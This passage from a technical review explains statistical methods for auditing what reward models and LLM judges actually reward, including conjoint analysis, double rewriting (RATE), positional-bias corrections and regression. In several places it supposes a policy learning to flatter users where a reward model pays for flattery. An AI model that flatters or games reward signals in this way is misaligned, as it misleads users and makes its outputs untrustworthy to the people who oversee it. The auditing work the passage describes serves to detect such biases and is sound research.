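Social scientists address a similar problem in people with conjoint analysis, which dates from the 1960s and became a standard tool in marketing. Respondents judge products or candidates that differ in several attributes. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) developed the method's modern form in political science, partly because classical survey experiments couldn't identify which component of a complex treatment mattered. The researcher draws each profile's attributes at random and estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much changing one attribute changes the probability of being chosen, averaged over the distribution of all the others. When the outcome is a reward score instead of a choice, the same calculation gives an average effective weight, such as the 0.5 for flattery. The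 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to conditional AMCEs, which hold another attribute at a set level and are defined in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026).

An AMCE computed from choices depends on which opponents the responses faced, so it is not an effective weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an extra 0.5 of reward raises a response's chance of winning by 12 percentage points if it was evenly matched with its opponent, but by only 2 points if it would already have won 95% of the time. The logistic regression is therefore the better way to recover weights from choices.

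Conjoint analysis assumes that earlier tasks don't affect later ones, and LLM judges satisfy this assumption more easily than people do. *MoCa* (2023), an early application of AMCEs to language models, lists this absence of carry-over among the method's conditions. If a judge starts each comparison with an empty context, earlier comparisons can't influence its choice.

The main criticisms of the AMCE apply to reward models almost unchanged. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, object that it depends on the distribution of the other attributes, and that most experiments give every profile equal weight. An auditor with a full factorial design can correct for this without collecting new scores, because the design measures the effect of flattery on both accurate and inaccurate responses. If those effects are 0.2 and 0.8, and 90% of the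 policy's responses are accurate, the average weight on flattery is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, instead of the 0.5 given by equal weighting.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Defenders of the measure reply that strength of preference ought to count, since candidates differ in many ways at once and the AMCE correctly gives an attribute's effect on expected vote share. Both points matter in an audit. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for flattery on 80% of prompts and subtracts 1.5 on the rest. The average weight is −0.14, yet a policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart will learn to flatter on most of them. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint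 Analysis* (2022) also warns that an AMCE close to zero doesn't show that an attribute is unimportant, because positive and negative effects may cancel out.

Random combinations can also be absurd. On the platform that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, freelancers with no completed projects couldn't have a badge or a rating, so the researchers merged the three signals into one attribute with five realistic levels. Responses have similar constraints. If flattery means agreeing with the user, no accurate answer can flatter a shopper who thinks that two 20% discounts make 40%. Forcing such a combination produces incoherent text, and the reward model may penalise it for that. Leaving the combination out avoids this problem, but *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) explains that restricting the combinations changes what the estimates mean. On prompts like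 the shopper's, the experiment could measure the weight on flattery only for inaccurate answers, where it is 0.8.

### Judges that favour a position

Judges that compare two responses often favour one position in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders and required them to choose one. The judges picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when the article came after them.

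Noise alone can produce some of these reversals. If a judge with no positional bias prefers one response with probability p, it will pick the same position in both orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across a panel of open models, too many for independent noise to explain. More capable judges reverse less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a rate of 32.0% for a small Qwen model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for MiniMax models. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, and counterfactual pairs are close by design.

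Presenting every pair in both orders is therefore essential, but averaging the two win rates is not enough. Suppose an edit is worth 0.4 on the log-odds scale and first position is worth 2.0. The edited version wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, for an average of 54%. Converting 54% back to log odds gives 0.17, less than half the true value. The auditor can recover the full 0.4 by adding a term for position to the logistic regression:

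P(edited version preferred) = σ(β_1 Δq_1 + β_2 Δq_2 + … + γz)

where z is 1 if the edited version comes first and −1 if it comes second. *DIAL* (2026) likewise treats display order as a variable in a Bradley-Terry model of judges' verdicts.

Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding, which reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65%. An auditor who adopts this procedure should count the "Equal" verdicts, because dropping them exaggerates weak preferences. If the training run uses forced choices without reflection, the auditor will be measuring a different judge from the one that will train the policy.

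Judges that rate one response at a time can have order effects as well. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the score options in a rubric and the order of the criteria can bias the ratings. It remedies this by balancing the orders across repeated ratings.

### Finding the exchange rate between two qualities

A trade-off experiment measures a ratio of weights directly. The auditor imposes a fixed loss in one quality and raises another until the judge is indifferent. If an increase of Δq_j exactly makes up for a loss of Δq_i, then r_j Δq_j = r_i Δq_i, and so

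r_i / r_j = Δq_j / Δq_i

Suppose a judge has the same weights as the earlier reward model, 1.0 per factual error avoided and 0.002 per extra word, but gives only a verdict on which of two responses is better. The auditor compares a correct response with versions that contain one error and 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900 extra words of relevant material. The judge usually prefers the correct response when the other version has 100 or 300 extra words, usually prefers the longer version at 700 or 900, and splits evenly at 500. Avoiding one error is therefore worth 500 extra words to this judge. Noise makes the switch more gradual but does not move it from 500, so the method works even when the auditor sees only verdicts and doesn't know how noisy the judge is.

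Positional bias moves the switching point. If this judge adds 0.4 to the reward of whichever response comes first, the longer response needs only 300 extra words when it comes first and 700 when it comes second, which still average to 500.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) used this method to measure how much money language models would accept for inconveniences to a user. It fitted a logistic curve to each model's decisions and took the price at which the model had a 50% probability of accepting. For a painful stimulus at half of the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at between €1 and €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150. Mixtral refused at every price tested, and some models treated money offered for no waiting time as suspicious. A reward model could behave similarly. If it stops rewarding length after 300 extra words, no amount of text will make up for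 an error, and the experiment gives only a lower limit on the ratio.

Because 500 words is a large change, the result is an average exchange rate over that range. Using a smaller loss, such as a minor imprecision instead of an outright error, brings it closer to the ratio of local slopes. Two qualities that are either present or absent can be compared through a third that varies in small steps, such as length. If one compliment makes up for the loss of 150 words, and it takes 500 words to make up for one error, then a compliment raises the reward by 0.3 times as much as an error lowers it.

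Some judges are too inconsistent for any exchange rate to describe them. *EconEvals* (2025) deals with this by reporting a reliability score alongside the interest rate that best fits a language model's choices. The score is based on how far the choices depart from those of a perfectly consistent chooser with that rate. An auditor who reports that an error is worth 500 words could add the same kind of score, so that readers can tell a judge that switches consistently at 500 words from one whose switching point varies between 100 and 900.

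## Editing text with a language model and correcting for unintended changes

Hoffmann and colleagues could change a freelancer's experience from five years to one without changing the rest of the profile, but prose has no separate field for politeness or accuracy. Making an answer more polite adds words, changes its rhythm and may soften a warning. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) define the ideal edited response as the one that would have resulted if a single attribute had been different and all other influences on the text had stayed the same. They consider such texts intractable to generate, so they use a language model to approximate them.

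An experimenter can also change a single attribute in many ways. For example, they can change a patient's gender in a medical question by swapping the pronouns or by editing a line that states it, and a model may react differently to the two edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Compared to What?* that every text edit is a compound treatment, combining the intended change with a particular wording. An estimated weight therefore describes one way of making the change, and an auditor who wants to generalise should try several.

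### Asking for a single change

To use RATE, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to adjust a response so that it had, for example, negative sentiment, and to change nothing else. The instruction partly defines the attribute. Asking for a more helpful response produces different rewrites from asking for a more helpful response that provides additional relevant information, so the two instructions measure different things. The researchers needed several rounds of reading the rewrites and revising the wording to find a good instruction. For instance, some of the original responses were questions, and GPT-4o tended to answer them until the researchers instructed it not to.

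Reading the rewrites shows whether the target attribute has changed, but it is a poor way to notice small off-target changes. In one test, Reber and colleagues asked for rewrites that changed whether a film review started with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They had misspelt 30% of the words in this review beforehand:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
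|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o removed the initial vowel but also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both spelt correctly, gives an estimated effect of zero.

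### Three ways to estimate the effect

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that sets W to w. The target is the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in reward from switching W from 0 to 1 with all else fixed.

The naive estimator uses no rewrites:

naive estimate = mean reward of responses with W = 1 − mean reward of responses with W = 0

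Comparing the average reward of texts with and without a quality W attributes to W the effect of everything that tends to accompany it in the dataset. If the negative reviews contain more typing errors, for example, the comparison counts the effect of better spelling as an effect of positive sentiment.

The other two estimators calculate a difference for each response and then average the differences:

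| Estimator | Response that has the attribute | Response that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-rewrite | R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) |
| Double-rewrite (RATE) | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

In RATE, the original response supplies the starting text but its score never enters the calculation.

Averaging over the n₁ responses that have the attribute gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Averaging over the n₀ responses that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The overall effect weights the two by their shares of the dataset:

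ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ATT and ATU can differ substantially, because responses that have an attribute often differ in other ways from those that lack it. Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses flatter the user, that removing the flattery would lower their reward by 0.1 on average (the ATT), and that adding flattery to the rest would raise their reward by 0.6 on average (the ATU). The ATE is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55. An auditor worried that training will teach the policy to flatter more should look at the ATU, since it measures how much reward the policy would gain by flattering where it currently doesn't.

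### Why the errors cancel, and when they don't

The argument for rewriting twice divides the attributes of a response into the target W, attributes Z that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and attributes ξ that it may alter, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

1. After a rewrite, ξ follows the same probability distribution whichever way the rewrite changed W.
2. The reward is a sum, R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ), so the attributes that rewriting may alter don't interact with the others.

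If a response has the attribute, its rewrite scores A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ′), and the rewrite of that rewrite scores A(x, 1, Z) + B(x, ξ″). Because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel on average when the first score is subtracted from the second, which leaves the effect of the attribute, A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z). With a single rewrite, the difference between the original's score and the rewrite's also contains B(x, ξ) − B(x, ξ′), where ξ describes the original text. For the misspelt review, that term accounted for the whole −2.0.

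The rewriter's mistakes can vary from one rewrite to the next, as long as each kind of mistake is equally common in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, RATE is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. They present the proof only as evidence that imperfect rewrites can yield a causal estimate.

The first assumption fails when the attribute doesn't suit the text. One response in Reber and colleagues' data included a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size or perfectly square. The question is neutral, but the dataset allowed only positive or negative labels, and the response was labelled negative. After it was rewritten to be positive and then negative again, the question described clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly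 square". If the reward model penalises the strange phrasing added by the negative rewrite, RATE will overstate the weight on positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and avoided datasets in which the attribute was often ill-defined.

Errors that accumulate also break the first assumption, because one side of each comparison has been through the rewriter twice and the other only once. Suppose every pass adds polish that raises the score by 0.1. The ATT is then 0.1 too high and the ATU 0.1 too low. The two errors cancel in the ATE if half the responses have the attribute, but if 80% have it, the ATE is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 too high. An auditor can check for this by rewriting a third time. The third rewrite has the same value of W as the first, so their average scores should match if errors don't accumulate.

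The second assumption fails if, for example, a compliment adds 0.4 to the reward of a well-written answer but only 0.1 to that of a careless one. The rewriter tidies the versions with and without the compliment, so RATE returns 0.4 even if the policy writes carelessly and would gain only 0.1.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true weights of a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they could infer the answer. In the first test, which the misspelt review comes from, they added errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, varied the proportion of misspelt words, and scored the reviews with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. As the proportion rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

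The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. Like a reward model, it takes in text and returns a number, but length should hardly affect that number. The paper describes a sample of 9,374 film reviews, although the counts in its appendix add up to 9,148. The researchers resampled the reviews into datasets ranging from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every positive review was long and every negative review short. As length and sentiment became more closely linked, the naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while RATE's stayed constant.

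A third test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer to estimate the weight that ArmoRM placed on helpfulness. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed constant as the researchers made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate grew with this correlation. Both estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant, and RATE's estimate varied less than the single-rewrite estimate.

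These tests were built to create confounding in the dataset, and they are convincing about that problem. They are less informative about faults in the rewriter. GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions of rewriting, so this error satisfies the first assumption almost perfectly. An initial vowel is also much easier to change in isolation than helpfulness.

An auditor can check for rewriter faults on any dataset by comparing the scores of the original texts with the scores of the same texts rewritten twice. Both versions have the same value of the target attribute W, so their scores would have the same distribution if the rewriter changed nothing else. When Reber and colleagues rewrote chat responses for sentiment and scored them with ArmoRM, the distribution shifted noticeably. Such a shift shows that a single rewrite would be unreliable, but it doesn't establish that rewriting twice removes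 the problem.

The correction is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at GPT-4o's batch prices, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review.

### Does length count for its own sake?

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive estimator with RATE on three open reward models from 2024: FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. OffsetBias was designed to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimates, it reduced the preference for length less than the naive estimates implied, and its training may have accidentally made it penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias", probably the best-known fault of reward models, may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

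One of its examples shows how this could happen. A terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134 with ArmoRM. The lengthened version scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the lengthened version gives an estimated length effect of 0.040, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.010. Part of the gap between these estimates is presumably due to tidier formatting, which both rewrites share. But the shortened version also explains points that the original merely listed. If shortening doesn't fully undo lengthening, the two rewrites differ less in length than the labels "longer" and "shorter" suggest, and RATE's estimate is too small. Dividing each score difference by the difference in word count would correct for this.

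If a rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, rewriting twice can't separate the effect of length from the effect of information. The estimated effect of length will then include both.

Later studies still find effects of length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, generated three answers to each school mathematics problem in a set: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. Padding changed how often each of the five reward models they tested preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, which Fein and colleagues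 attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. A language model wrote the padding, and there was no second rewrite to correct for its errors, so clumsy or mistaken additions may explain some of the apparent penalty for padding.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used double rewriting, reports that models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The average effect could still be small, since many small gains may outnumber a few large losses.

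Other findings come from unedited text. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The highest-scoring response was also the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits a logistic regression to choices between short descriptions of everyday scenarios, and finds that each extra token raises the log odds of winning by 0.07 to 0.14. Neither result separates the effect of length from the effect of the content in the extra words.

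The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the results measure different things. RATE estimates the average change in reward between a longer and a shorter rewrite, the mathematics experiment measures how often padding changes which answer wins, and the correlations describe how length and reward vary together in natural text. The evidence supports the claim that naive figures overstated the weight on length in the three reward models from 2024, but not the broader claim that length has no effect on reward models' scores. For newer models, an auditor shouldn't assume even the sign of length's effect.

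Developers who confuse these quantities may apply the wrong remedy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response. The methods had removed useful information as well as padding.

The naive figure can still help predict how early training will change average length, if the auditor calculates it from the policy's own responses to each prompt. Shapira and colleagues found that this change depends on the covariance between length and reward, whatever the cause of that covariance. If rewarded information takes more words, the policy's responses will grow longer even when the effective weight on length is zero.

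### Alternatives to rewriting twice

A paraphrase can serve as the control instead of a second rewrite. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the model's sensitivity to gender was indistinguishable from its general sensitivity to wording. For their main analyses, Yang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each prompt, changing about the same fraction of tokens as the targeted edit. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical benchmark remained statistically significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

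These experiments counted changed answers, but an auditor could apply the same idea to a reward model by subtracting the paraphrase's score from the edited version's:

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, paraphrase of y)

Both texts have then been through an editor only once, so errors do not accumulate. But the two instructions differ, so the off-target changes may differ too. A rewriter told to make an answer warmer might correct every misspelling, while one told to paraphrase a few words might leave most misspellings in place. It would be sensible to use both controls on a sample of responses and investigate any attribute for which they give different results.

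Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) combine several corrections in *BiasReducer*. For verbosity and emoji, they subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite. For confidence and formatting, they edit in both directions. They also reserve a separate component of their model for changes that all the rewrites share, so that general polish doesn't count towards any named attribute. Their calculations need access to the reward model's internal representations. With a black-box model, the constant b in the regression on score differences plays a similar role to that separate component.

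Another option is to adjust statistically for unintended changes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, find that naive estimates from text experiments are substantially biased even when a language model generates the variation deliberately. They propose residualising, which removes the variation that the text's other features account for. This can only correct for features the auditor has measured, whereas rewriting twice doesn't require the auditor to list what the rewriter might have changed.

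### Explaining one comparison at a time

Contrastive explanations address why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, which an average effect doesn't explain. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) introduced them for reward models. Given a chosen response and a rejected one, a language model makes the chosen response worse in one respect, or the rejected response better, and the reward model scores the result. An edit that flips the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

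The method covers 15 attributes: avoidance of answering, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. GPT-4o first identifies the words in a response related to an attribute, then rewrites the response, focusing its changes on those words. Without the first step, the rewrites differed more from the originals, and on a dataset about helpfulness the share of comparisons with semifactuals for both responses fell from 74% to 13%.

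Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small open reward models and three datasets. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those from HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer. Two simpler ways of generating edits succeeded in at most 26% of comparisons, mainly because they rarely improved a rejected response enough for the reward model to prefer it.

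Counting how often changing each attribute flips a reward model's preference gives a rough profile of the model. Only one of the three models was trained on the harmlessness dataset, and on that dataset it reacted the most distinctively of the three to edits that made a chosen response more harmful. The profile therefore recovered a known fact about the model's training.

The explanations can also reveal differences between reward models that prefer the same reply. Two of the models preferred a reply that withheld private information about a phone number over one that tried to find the number's owner. Edits to five attributes, including assertiveness and relevance, reversed the first model's preference. Only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's preference, which suggests that it depended more on privacy.

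After noticing that a rude edit had raised the score of a reply to a question about betting on dog fights, the researchers collected 110 cases in which GPT-4o had inserted "the hell" into a reply such as "What do you mean?" The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of cases. Two stronger models with eight billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%.

Like win rates, however, flip rates depend on how close the original comparison was, so they are not effective weights. The editing prompt also requires a response that is better or worse than its rival overall, not just in the named attribute, and the method doesn't correct for off-target changes. An auditor who has the scores can subtract the original response's score from the edited one's to get a single-rewrite estimate, which has the faults already described.

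*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) adds a check in both directions. It trains a language model to propose a specific behaviour that might explain a preference. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises that response's score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that one's. A rewriter that polishes every text it edits makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, so an explanation is less likely to pass because of polish alone. With FsfairX, one of the reward models in the RATE experiments, 21% of explanations from the older contrastive method met both conditions, compared with 48% from the best version of the new method. The test checks only the direction of each change, so an edit that moves the score by 0.01 counts as much as one that moves it by 2.

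## Fitting weights to existing responses

Developers and benchmark builders already have large collections of responses with scores or verdicts. An auditor can measure the attributes of these responses, instead of editing them, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the scores. The arithmetic is the same as for perturbations, but nobody has controlled how the responses differ. The fitted weights therefore describe how scores and attributes vary together, which may not match how the score would change if one attribute changed alone.

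For a judge that picks the better of responses A and B, the logistic model from the perturbation experiments becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(b + w·d)

Here d lists the differences between the two responses, and w·d means w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … In the simplest coding, d_i is 1 if A has more of attribute i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither clearly does. The constant b captures any bias towards whichever response is labelled A.

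### One reward model before and after training

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fitted weights to numerical scores. They used 160,800 pairs of dialogues from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of each pair. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue as having or lacking 19 features. Two were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence, that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. The regression was

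R(x_k, y) = a_k + w_1 f_1(y) + w_2 f_2(y) + … + error

where f_i(y) is 1 if the dialogue has feature i and 0 otherwise. The constant a_k is different for each pair, so it absorbs the arbitrary amount c(x) that can be added to every score on a prompt.

Revel and colleagues applied this to two open reward models from OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus the Anthropic dataset. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores cover ranges of similar width, so a change of scale doesn't explain the shift. Training on harmlessness data should cause such a shift, which is some evidence that the fitted weights reflect something real about the models.

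In 26% of pairs, the second model still gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Revel and colleagues think the dataset partly explains this, since GPT-4 Turbo judged the two responses equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs. Because each pair has its own constant, those pairs also provide no direct information about the weights on the two target features.

### What 21 judges notice and what they prioritise

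*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights to the verdicts of 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. Asking every attribute question in both display orders took 182.7 million calls. An ordinary audit would be much smaller, but one judge, 2,000 pairs and 20 attributes would still require 80,000 calls.

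Judges often agreed on how two responses differed but chose different winners. When two of the 19 judges in the main analysis disagreed about the winner, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers to a question about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading on insight rated the first more insightful. The main analysis excluded two small models that picked whichever response was shown second about 80% of the time.

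The 85.9% figure covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same reading in both display orders, about 22% of the total for those pairs. With a single reading per comparison, agreement falls to 69.5%. Agreement was also lower for some of the attributes that mattered most. Across all 21 judges, judges with different winners agreed 66.0% of the time on the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy.

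Cao and colleagues then fitted the logistic model to each judge's own verdicts. To test whether the weights were reproducible, they fitted the model separately to two halves of the data, correlated the two sets of weights and adjusted the correlation upwards to estimate the reliability of a fit to all the data. This split-half reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights of two different judges had a mean correlation of 0.609. If all 19 judges had the same weights, estimation noise would have lowered this mean only to 0.944, so most of the difference between judges is not due to noise. For instance, Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

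That reliability requires a lot of data. When Cao and colleagues fitted the same 87 weights to one dataset at a time, the average correlation between halves ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, even though the largest datasets contained more than 4,000 pairs. An auditor with a few thousand pairs should therefore fit far fewer attributes.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

Telling a judge what to value would be easier, and Cao and colleagues tried this with four judges. For each dataset, they found the weights that best reproduced its reference labels, wrote the six attributes with the largest weights into a rubric and gave the rubric to the judge. They then compared the judge's fitted weights with these target weights by cosine similarity, scaled so that 100 means identical proportions.

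| Judge | Agreement with labels, without and with rubric | Similarity to target weights, without and with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% → 66.8% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% → 68.1% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% → 73.3% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% → 68.1% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

The rubric improved every judge's agreement with the labels, but it moved the smallest judge's weights away from the target. For all four judges, the original attribute readings predicted the new verdicts less well than they had predicted the old verdicts. The rubric may have changed how the judges read the attributes as well as how they combined them, and the experiment can't separate the two.

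Asking a judge to report its own weights is also unreliable. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to use known weights. The training examples were choices by 100 fictional shoppers, each with random weights on five attributes of a product, such as the ceiling height of a flat. Weights fitted to the models' later choices correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The weights the models reported correlated with the fitted ones at only 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of accurate reports raised those figures to 0.74 and 0.75. A judge's own account could therefore suggest which attributes to measure, but an auditor shouldn't use its numbers as estimates of its weights.

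Some rubric-based rewards do have explicit weights, which software adds up for the criteria that a response meets. Even then, the stated weight of a criterion can differ from the effective weight of a quality. If ten criteria count for 0.1 each and three of them require a recommendation in different words, adding a recommendation raises the score by 0.3. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the less informative of two answers wins because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. The paper's remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and to calculate weights from its answers. This should reduce double counting, but the calculation uses only the prompt and the rubric, so it can't show how an existing reward model behaves.

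### Omitted variables

A split-half test detects random error. It can't detect an error that affects both halves in the same way.

Suppose that a reward model gives 1 point per unit of detail and nothing for length, and that detail rises by 0.6 units for each extra unit of length in the available responses. A regression of the score on length alone gives length a weight of 0.6. In general,

fitted weight on length = r_length + r_detail × (increase in detail per unit of length)

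Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias, and it can reverse the sign of a fitted weight. If the reward model actually subtracts 0.2 per unit of length, the fitted weight is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model rewards padding. More data will make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but won't remove the bias. The naive estimator that Reber and colleagues compared with double rewriting is the simplest regression of this kind, with one attribute and no controls.

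Adding an omitted feature to the regression removes the bias caused by leaving it out, but only if the auditor has thought to measure that feature. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed the reward in three training environments on a judge's harmfulness score. Adding surface features of the text, such as hedging and the number of question marks, raised the share of variation explained (R²) by about 0.19 in two of the environments. The reward in those two environments therefore depended on, or varied with, something besides harmfulness. Leaving the surface features out would bias the estimated weight on harmfulness only to the extent that they vary with harmfulness.

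Including every criterion in a judge's rubric may not be enough either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) used regression to predict judges' overall verdicts from their own scores on each criterion. Even with curved effects and interactions allowed, R² ranged from 0.10 for one DeepSeek model to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Noise in the verdicts accounts for part of the unexplained variation, but we can learn little about what a judge rewards from weights that explain only a tenth of the variation.

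Adding attributes to a regression also changes what each weight means. If the regression includes both informativeness and level of detail, the weight on detail is the value of extra detail that doesn't make the response more informative. That weight could be close to zero even if adding useful detail to a response would raise its score considerably.

Relationships between attributes, and the biases they cause, vary between datasets. In Cao and colleagues' data, choosing the more verbose response matched the reference label 79% of the time in Nectar and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. The two datasets differ in how they define a better response and how they pair responses, so neither figure measures the value of length itself.

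### Correlated attributes

When two attributes nearly always occur together, the data contain few cases that could show which of them the reward model responds to. The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R_i²)

R_i² is the share of the variation in attribute i that the other attributes explain. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.9, R_i² is 0.81 and the variance of each estimated weight is 5.3 times what it would be if length and detail were uncorrelated. The auditor therefore needs 5.3 times as many responses for the same precision.

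Revel and colleagues followed a common rule and removed features with a variance inflation factor above 5. This makes the remaining estimates more precise but can bring back omitted-variable bias. If an auditor drops detail because it is too closely related to length, the estimated weight on length will also include the effect of detail.

Cao and colleagues kept all 87 attributes and used regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This keeps the estimates stable but spreads weight among similar attributes. If two attributes were always identical in the data and the judge responded to only one of them, the penalty would be smallest when each got half the weight. Their list includes depth, explanatory depth, level of detail, elaboration and informativeness. Depth has the smallest average weight of all 87, possibly because most of its weight went to its near-synonyms. Cao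 and colleagues warn that correlated attributes and regularisation affect the coefficients. The weight would be shared in the same way in both halves of the data, so high reliability does not rule out this problem.

When length and detail are strongly correlated, reporting their combined weight is often better. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are measured in standard deviations, the variance of the sum of the two weights is a fifth of the variance of either one. The auditor can then say fairly precisely how much the score rises when length and detail increase together, without claiming to know which is responsible.

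### Halo effects

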